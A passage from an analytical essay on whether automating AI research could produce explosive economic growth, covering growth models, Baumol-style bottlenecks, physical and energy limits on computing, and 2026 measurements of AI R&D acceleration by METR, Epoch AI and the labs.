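They also assume that machines wear out slowly, although their cost estimate is based on each chip running for three years. If a third of the machine workforce and 5% of other capital needed replacing every year, the same equations would give growth of about 9%, and growth of 30% would require a saving rate of about 35%. China saves more than that, so the threshold is still achievable, but it is harder to reach than the original calculation suggests. Growth in this model is also exponential, so the growth rate would jump far above today's and then stay constant.

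Erdil and Besiroglu review nine counterarguments and estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They think regulation could be enough to prevent it, though most ways of doing so would need lasting global coordination.

### Kinds of research that feed one another

A single *r* for the whole economy hides large differences between industries, since *r* is about 5 for chips and 0.32 overall. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models several research sectors, each of which can raise the productivity of the others. For example, better software supplies more AI researchers to design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers to improve software. Higher output also pays for more chips and research.

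Whether growth accelerates depends on the whole network. Suppose a 1% rise in software raises yearly additions to software by 0.7% and to hardware by 0.4%, while a 1% rise in hardware raises yearly additions to software by 0.5% and to hardware by 0.8%. Neither can sustain acceleration by itself, because 0.7 and 0.8 are below 1. But if both rise by 1%, the additions to each rise by 1.2%, so growth in both speeds up. The network's dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.2, the factor by which it amplifies a mix of improvements whose proportions stay the same. Growth accelerates if this factor is above 1.

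*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues for a wider audience, reports that in a calibrated model, growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. Automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research would have about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods.

A simplified version of the model shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose AI can do a share *x* of the tasks in every sector, and the AI workforce equals the number of chips times their quality times the efficiency of the software. Growth then accelerates if

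$$x\,(r_{\text{chips}} + r_{\text{software}} + 1.5) > 1$$

The 1.5 covers the rest of the economy, assuming that capital earns 35% of income and that *r* is 0.32 outside the two AI sectors.

| *r* for chips | *r* for software | Share of tasks AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 0 | 1.4 | about a third |
| 0 | 0 | 67% |

The 13% threshold is therefore surprising mostly because of the chip industry. It assumes that the returns to chip research stay as high as they were between 1971 and 2014, and it doubles if *r* for chips falls to 1.

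In an illustrative simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of tasks everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified version, software would need an *r* above 1 if software research were the only automated sector and the supply of chips stayed fixed. With 5% automation in the other sectors, it needs just under 0.7. This difference matters a great deal because we can't tell from the evidence on software whether *r* is above 1.

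Cunningham and colleagues state a similar condition, in which the contributions of three loops must add up to more than 1. The core loop works through better algorithms. In the second, income pays for training compute and data, and in the third, it pays for research compute. Their rough estimate for the core loop was 0.56, so the two economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.44 together. Nobody has measured them well enough to say whether they do. Both can operate inside one company, since an AI developer with rising revenue can buy more chips long before AI visibly affects national output.

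Davidson and colleagues add that if the feedback is only slightly stronger than the threshold, output may take many decades to become infinite. Their thresholds also depend on the assumption that AI output can make up for slow progress on tasks that only people can do. Critics mostly attack this assumption.

### Sectors that resist automation

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Spending therefore tends to shift from the sectors that improve fastest to those that improve slowly, which come to dominate it. Television sets have become cheap, while health care and child care take up more of household budgets.

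Suppose the tasks people still have to do make up a fifth of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the automated ones is 0.5. Making the automated tasks a hundred times more productive raises output only 4.8-fold, and the human tasks then account for 96% of costs. Even an infinite improvement would raise output no more than fivefold.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that such a ceiling limits the level of output but does little to limit how fast output grows on the way there. A fivefold rise over ten years is 17% growth a year, and over five years it is 38%. An economy with severe bottlenecks could therefore still pass their 30% threshold for a few years, if automation came quickly enough.

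For growth to stay that fast, the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking. In the example, the ceiling on output is inversely proportional to this share, so sustaining 30% growth for a decade means cutting the share from 20% to about 1.5%. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important but reply that sufficiently fast automation can overcome them. They are correct, but sustained growth then depends on how soon AI can do the last few percent of tasks, which may well be the hardest.

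In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used the history of American automation to calibrate a model with such weak links. Growth accelerates in the model, but so slowly that output is only a few percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about a fifth higher by 2060. That adds roughly half a percentage point a year to growth. The historical calibration is the model's main strength, because it reflects a century of automation that produced no explosion, but it is also the main limitation, because that record offers little evidence about AI that learns new kinds of work much faster than earlier machines took them over.

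#### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. He argued that growth can take off only if information technology substitutes easily for other things. Consumers would then spend a rising share of their money on information-heavy goods as these got cheaper. Productivity growth would speed up, and the share of national income going to capital owners would climb towards 100%.

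Most of his tests came out negative. He found no sign of the shift in consumer spending, and productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that extrapolating them put the turning point about a century or more away.

The tests are useful because anyone can repeat them with new data. The 2021 results are weaker evidence about the future, because AI did very little of the economy's work in the period they cover. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 8% of tasks doubles growth and automating 13% makes it explosive, so the warning signs could appear only shortly before the change.

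#### Whether anyone would buy the output

Hammond worries instead that people have to consume what machines produce. Even if a pizzeria keeps getting better at making pizza, people eventually tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and knowing how to make pizza doesn't help much with hamburgers. Increasing returns in one business therefore don't lead to increasing returns for the whole economy. He expects AI to produce a series of S-curves that raise growth for a time, possibly by a lot, but struggles to imagine sustained 30% growth.

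The pizza example is less convincing for AI that can do many kinds of work, because such AI could switch to making hamburgers as easily as customers switch to buying them. Output also includes investment, so the economy could keep growing by building chips, power stations and laboratories even if people had all the consumer goods they wanted. Hammond answers that investment without customers ends in collapsing profits and empty buildings. That has happened before, but a general appeal to limited demand doesn't show that it would happen at 5%, 10% or 30% growth.

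### Fast AI progress without fast economic growth

AI could accelerate sharply while economic output grew much as before, if the acceleration were limited to the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. Output would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept producing, fast enough, what Cunningham and colleagues call broad capabilities, those useful in the rest of the economy.

For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in six months, then in three, then in six weeks, and so on, so that the formula reaches infinity within a year. Suppose also that the first doubling raises output by 4%, the second by 2%, the third by 1%, and so on. Output then grows steadily at about 8% a year, and the explosion in algorithms makes the economy about 8% larger in total. If each doubling's contribution to output shrank more slowly, output growth would accelerate too.

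AI's contribution to economic growth could shrink if there is too little data outside programming. Companies might also be slow to reorganise around AI, or the law might require a person to approve a drug or sign off on a building. If AI were good at most jobs but not at the ones that had come to account for most costs, those jobs would also limit the gains. Slow growth in output would therefore be poor evidence that AI progress itself had stopped accelerating.

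The economy could also accelerate without an explosion in AI research. If AI can do enough ordinary work, some of the output can be spent on more chips, which do more work, and growth rises even if the algorithms don't improve. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would make the change faster, but may not be enough without automated production.

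## How much room physics and resources leave

An economy that turns its output into more chips still has to power and cool them, so its growth must eventually stop. People disagree about how much it can grow before then. The limits are easiest to compare in doublings, because one that sounds distant may be only a few doublings away. A limit that leaves room for a hundredfold improvement allows fewer than seven doublings, while the thousandfold rise used here as a yardstick for an explosion takes about ten.

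### The heat cost of a calculation

Erasing information releases heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least

$$E = k_B\,T\ln 2$$

where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k<sub>B</sub>* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, and nothing in the output tells you which pair it received.

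Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why for CMOS, the standard digital chip technology. Random heat would keep flipping a switch that ran on the minimum energy, so a reliable switch needs roughly ten to a few hundred times as much. Even a very lean circuit switches 30 to 3,000 times for one operation on 4-bit numbers. The chip must also charge the wires between its transistors, which probably takes more energy than the switching. By the paper's figures, an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging that wire at 0.7 volts takes about 8,000 times the Landauer minimum.

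Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would save 92% of the energy in a wire, because that energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Below about 0.2 volts, leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Some engineers think practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would save only about half.

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can reach at most about 207 times the H100's efficiency, which is between seven and eight doublings. Their uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, which widens the range to between five and ten doublings. If efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, as it has for leading AI chips, it will reach the central estimate around 2038, about 16 years after the H100's release.

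The same ceiling limits how cheap computing can get. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free, the electricity would still cost $3,000, so computing would be only 11 times cheaper. With a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency as well, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper, which is about 11 doublings of computing per dollar. A developer with a flat budget could therefore get a thousand times as much computing from conventional hardware, but not much more unless energy also became cheaper.

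### Smaller transistors and reversible circuits

Shrinking transistors further will be slow. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates falls from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037, less than one doubling of density. The physical limit seems to be a transistor width somewhere between 2.5 and 15 nanometres, which would allow three to eight doublings. Stacking transistors in layers avoids shrinking them, but the heat from every layer has to leave through the same surface. The H100 already gives off up to 700 watts from a chip of about eight square centimetres, roughly ten times the heat per unit of area of a kitchen hob. If energy per operation doesn't fall as fast as density rises, many of the extra transistors will have to stay idle.

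Engineers have overcome predicted limits before. In the early 2000s, the industry expected leakage current to account for most of a chip's power use by the end of the decade. Manufacturers then adopted fin-shaped transistors, which leak far less. The 207-fold estimate likewise covers only conventional designs, leaving out chips that compute inside their memory or send signals as light.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the ceiling for any computing that erases information at about 3 million times the efficiency of today's chips, or 21 to 22 doublings. The estimate assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, each at the Landauer minimum energy. It includes no energy for reliability or wires, so it is better read as an upper bound than a forecast.

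Even that bound doesn't apply to reversible computing, which *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls the only way around the Landauer limit. A reversible computer can reconstruct each step's inputs from its outputs, so it doesn't have to erase anything. Its circuits recover most of their energy instead of losing it as heat, but to do this they have to move charge slowly. In the ideal case, a circuit running at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth of the energy per step, so a hundred times as many chips could do ten times the computing on the same power. Reversible computing would therefore ease a power shortage, but it would require many more chips and a substantial redesign of them.

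### Power, chips and money to 2030

The total amount of computing also depends on how many chips people can build and run. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from 270 in 2020, according to International Energy Agency figures in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*. At that rate, their use doubles every six years. The largest AI sites are growing much faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

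By mid-2026, AI computing used tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so AI's share is roughly 1%. Raising it to 30% would take five doublings, or a little over four years if AI's total power use grew as fast as that of the record-setting sites. After that, AI could grow only about as fast as electricity supply and chip efficiency allowed.

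Getting connected to the grid is a more immediate problem. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that slow connections have led developers to plan their own gas-fired generation, though many of these projects are still at an early stage. Developers have also signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024.

Chip supply has kept up better than one might have feared. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* reported that production was held back by shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. It still forecast enough capacity by 2030 to devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training, with a range from 20 to 400 million. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million for all purposes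 by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows no sign of a stall, since Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed AI chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

Money may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the largest American cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The Information has called capital the primary bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which examines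 Anthropic's plans, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right, because one company with fast-growing revenue can raise money even if the whole industry can't keep expanding at the same rate.

Growth in compute could slow before funding runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build, and that investors will want to see returns on one round of spending before funding the next.

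### Why compute cannot outgrow the economy for long

If AI investment is 1% of world output, its share can double fewer than seven times before it reaches 100%. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate while world output grew by 5% in money terms, it would reach 10% of output in under five years and 100% in under ten. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to the economy's growth rate, and further growth in compute would have to come mostly from better chips.

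The leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Compute therefore can't keep growing at its present pace in an ordinary economy, but this argument doesn't rule out an economic explosion in which compute and output grow together.

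#### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on AI's time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take skilled people, that AI completes with a given reliability. In their model,

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

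where each *g* is a growth rate and *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Compute counts twice because it trains larger models and also runs the experiments that improve algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

This requires *γ* to stay constant. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. The relation held fairly well as training compute rose about 10,000-fold, but it flattened slightly at the top of that range.

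The projection of future compute is based on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI would then first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens in the years of slower growth. If *γ* falls as compute rises, for which the flattening is weak evidence, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

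The model rules out a software explosion by assuming that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research. It therefore forecasts the effect of a slowdown in compute growth if the software loop doesn't take hold, and isn't evidence that the loop will fail to do so. Including human researchers as an input changes the result little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Compute growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

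### How efficient learning could become

Better software could make up for scarce hardware, but nobody knows how far it can improve. The usual reference point is the brain, which Davidson and Houlden used to set the limit in their simulation. They assume that it does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and they expect training the first AI that can fully automate AI research to take between a hundred and a million times as many operations as thirty years of human learning. They then estimate how far AI could improve on human learning:

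| Possible advantage over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning method | 3 to 30 times |
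| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these together gives a range from 7,000 to about 10<sup>14</sup>. They cut the upper figure to 10<sup>10</sup>, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning gives the range used in their simulation, 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>, or 20 to 53 doublings.

This is very weak evidence. The largest item applies a rule for training language models to the brain, treating each connection between nerve cells as a parameter and each second of life as one data point. The rest are mostly guesses, as Davidson and Houlden admit. They note that the largest gain on record is about a hundredfold in three years, for training a model to the level of GPT-2. Erdil and Barnett, whom they cite, doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement, or about three doublings.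 Thorstad adds that researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for so long that some may already be close to the best possible.

One could also object that evolution did part of the brain's training. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't contain much of what an adult knows. But it could contain a very efficient learning method that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to find. The brain therefore shows that such a method is possible, but not that engineers will find one quickly.

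Comparisons of energy use are no more certain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so if it performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it does about 36 times as many operations per joule as an H100 does at 16-bit precision. If each of the brain's operations is equivalent to only a 4-bit operation, scaling the H100's figure to that precision reduces the gap to about twofold.

### What follows from a ceiling

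In doublings, the central estimates are:

| Ceiling | Room left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of conventional chips, from the H100 | 207-fold | 7.7 |
| Efficiency of any chip that erases bits | 3 million-fold | 21.5 |
| Energy for AI, using sunlight on Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 |
| Energy for AI, using all the sun's output | a billion-fold more | 30 more |
| Software | 10<sup>13</sup>-fold | 43 |

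All but the first come from Davidson and colleagues, who call their work a rough note. Any such ceiling makes unlimited growth impossible. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. Physics rules that out if capabilities depend on effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency).

A ceiling rules out a large but finite explosion only if the ceiling is low. If Erdil and Barnett are right about software, a self-improvement loop on fixed hardware would end after about three doublings, well short of Good's prediction. If the ceiling is 43 doublings away, it can't prevent an explosion. Thorstad is right that physical constraints will eventually slow growth, but his argument doesn't show that this will happen before machines far surpass us.

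These are doublings of effective compute, not of intelligence. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase, or twenty doublings, would make AI researchers a thousand times as numerous and let them think four times as fast. Each would also be ahead of the best human expert by about three times that expert's lead over a typical one. That would transform research, but it seems well short of Chalmers's AI++, which is as far beyond the best human as that person is beyond a mouse.

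Progress may not be fast even if its limits are far away. In the typical case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress stops accelerating after about eight doublings, with most of the possible improvement still left.

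## What measurements of AI progress show so far

By November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR had all published estimates of how much AI already speeds up AI research. Such an estimate compares the actual pace of progress with the pace that the same people, chips and money would have produced without AI's help. Nobody can observe that second pace, so the estimate depends heavily on the method used to infer it.

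A steep trend doesn't settle the matter, as Burtsev also warned, because the inputs to research have been growing steeply too. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort, *g<sub>R</sub>*, by averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending:

$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\,g_i$$

Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on pay and the rest on computing for experiments. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, both close to recent rates, research effort triples every year even without any contribution from AI. This calculation should also include the computing that runs AI agents, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its share of spending. In a short note on their paper, Whitfill and Cunningham say they are most uncertain about how much better models speed up algorithmic progress.

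### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

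$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* measures how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4<sup>−1/*b*</sup>, which is a quarter of *h* when *b* is 1.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds in about half of its attempts at tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the AI itself usually works for less than two hours. Its success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

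| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks twice over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last row comes from the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) repeats the headline figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, including a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

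The series sped up around 2024. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. The November figure is about 110 days, so there is no sign of a further speed-up. AI research assistants probably did not cause the change in 2024, because Anthropic says Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code until early 2025.

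METR's measurements have been least reliable for the most capable models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the lengths of some of the long ones were guessed rather than measured. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added much longer tasks.

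Unlike most real work, the tasks are also self-contained and a program can usually grade them. For comparison, METR times people who know as little about the project as a new hire would. The November update therefore includes some tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results matter for the feedback loop because choosing a research direction is much more like designing an evaluation than like fixing a bug.

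### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats a model's score on each benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and on this scale GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

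This series also sped up in 2024, with the best score rising about 90% faster after April than before, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian outlet iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is too small to count as an acceleration, especially since the two figures come from different versions of the index.

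The two measures agree fairly well. Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the index has risen about five points with each doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. But "twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points a year, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units.

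### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies can see their own research, but most of what they publish describes how much they use AI, which is an input to research. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure doesn't distinguish code for a new training method from code for a routine test.

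Anthropic's index of research led by Claude is a more relevant measure. It estimates the share of AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so errors in how Claude judges its own contribution would bias the index. The 26% figure may also overstate Claude's contribution to progress, because Claude may lead the easier work.

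OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By its definition, this is a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents working on the company's own research tasks:

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
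|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the rise could understate or overstate the improvement.

Use of agents grew much faster than their success rate. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. A researcher running six agents may get far less than six times as much done, and OpenAI didn't measure how much more researchers got done.

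A survey in the same report allows a rough estimate, though. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. If doubling both staff and computing would double a team's output, losing 40% of the staff reduces output by at most 40%. Agents that make up for that loss therefore raise output by at most 67%. With the equal weights for thinking and computing that Davidson and Houlden use, the headcount answer implies a gain of 29% and the computing answer a gain of 20%.

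These are opinions, and people may misjudge what they would lose. But the opinions fit iXBT's report that OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One pretraining specialist, however, said an agent had suggested important ideas.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that of the earlier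 period.

Most of the public evidence for a speedup comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), alternative analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more to the benchmarks.

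The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Naam argues that much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would be compatible with the steady pace of the frontier as a whole.

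#### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Training compute is only one input, however. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. This is the strongest challenge to METR's attribution, because staff, data and computing for experiments could all have grown faster while training compute stayed on trend.

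Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to achieve it too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

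Anthropic's statements differ less from METR's than they seem to. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it again found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when the plausible range is 1.3 to 3. It matters mainly for Anthropic's safety policy, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

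Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and these polls were informal too.

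Even so, a twelvefold gain for staff may speed up progress only modestly. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with their central values, twelve times as much thinking multiplies the pace of software progress by 12<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 2.1. If software accounts for half of all progress and the other half, from computing, continues at its usual rate, total progress is about 1.55 times as fast.

#### Whether the loop sustains itself

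A doubled pace could be a one-off gain, since the loop sustains itself only if each index point adds more than about 15% to research effort. The rise from sixfold to twelvefold productivity would meet that threshold only if the newer model were less than five points better than Mythos 5. At twice Epoch's usual pace of 14 points a year, Anthropic would gain five points in about two months. The newer model had "a few months" of progress, so even these generous self-reports probably fall short of the threshold, though not by much.

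METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, whether in algorithms, data or computing. But its assessment of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

### Trials and real work

A 2025 randomized trial by METR gives good reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

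Because the trial used models from early 2025, its result is now mainly evidence about the reliability of self-reports. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speed-up but couldn't measure it well. Many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and the remaining tasks probably understated the benefit. Randomized trials get harder to run as the tool becomes more useful, which may be why there is still no reliable estimate for 2026.

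More code also doesn't mean proportionally more progress. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. An argument by Thomas Kwa of METR helps to interpret such gaps. Suppose developers spend half their time on work other than coding, and can neither shorten nor replace that work. Then code output can at most double, even if coding takes no time. If output more than doubles, developers must be either replacing other work with code, for example by testing many ideas instead of thinking carefully about a few, or writing code of little value.

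#### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

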